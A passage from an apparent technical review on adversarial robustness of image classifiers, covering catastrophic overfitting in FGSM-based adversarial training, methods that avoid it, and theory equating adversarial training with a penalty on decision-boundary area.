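These results show that keeping the loss linear is enough to prevent the collapse. It is less clear whether the breakdown of linearity causes the collapse. A network that resists FGSM but not PGD must have a nonlinear loss, because with a linear loss PGD could do no better than FGSM. The breakdown of linearity is therefore part of the collapse, and something else may cause it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) proposes that the network learns to recognize the FGSM perturbation as a trigger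 for the correct label, much like a backdoor planted in the training data.

Several methods also prevent the collapse without a linearity penalty. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found that they could drop GradAlign's alignment term and keep only the noise on the images. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the shape of the single step. It reports 49.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, within half a point of the best single-step method in its comparison. The same recipe with an ordinary FGSM step collapsed in one of three runs. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, concluded from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary.

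A network with 86.7% accuracy under FGSM and none under PGD is also a warning about tests that use only FGSM. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train a network one layer at a time, with no error signal passing back through the whole network. At each layer, they add a classification loss to the penalty

| d_F / d_B − α |,

where d_F is the total squared distance between the layer's responses to images of different classes, d_B is the same for images of one class, and α is a target slightly above 1. The aim is to keep each class compact and separate from the others inside the network. It puts no direct limit on the curvature of the boundary in pixel space.

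Their main experiments used fully connected networks with three hidden layers on MNIST and on downsized greyscale CIFAR-10 images. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, and their accuracy fell more slowly under FGSM and random noise. But they used tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, so their gradients can become very small. The experiments didn't include PGD or gradient-free attacks, so the gain could be partly due to gradient masking.

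### Adversarial training as a penalty on the boundary's area

There is also a theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to flatten decision boundaries, whether or not flatness itself makes the network robust. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) proved in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* that, for two classes and a classifier of unrestricted form, adversarial training is equivalent to minimizing ordinary error plus a penalty on the boundary's perimeter.

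If each error counts as 1, the quantity to minimize is the adversarial risk defined earlier, which has two parts:

adversarial risk = error rate + share of images that are correct but within ε of the boundary.

The last term is the amount of data in a thin layer around the boundary. For small ε, it is roughly ε times the boundary's area (its length in two dimensions), with each piece of the boundary weighted by the density of data there. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, as ε shrinks to zero, the solutions approach a classifier whose boundary has the smallest weighted area among all classifiers with the lowest possible error.

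In two dimensions with evenly spread data, waves that rise and fall by a tenth of their wavelength make a boundary about 10% longer than a straight one, so the penalty favours straightening them. In higher dimensions, a surface of least area needs only zero mean curvature where the data are evenly spread, so it can still bend strongly towards an image in one direction and away from it in another, as a saddle does.

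Training can also lower the penalty by moving the decision boundary to where there are few images, which increases their distance from the boundary without necessarily flattening it. If natural images lie near a low-dimensional manifold, any part of the boundary more than ε away from them adds nothing to the penalty, however sharply it curves.
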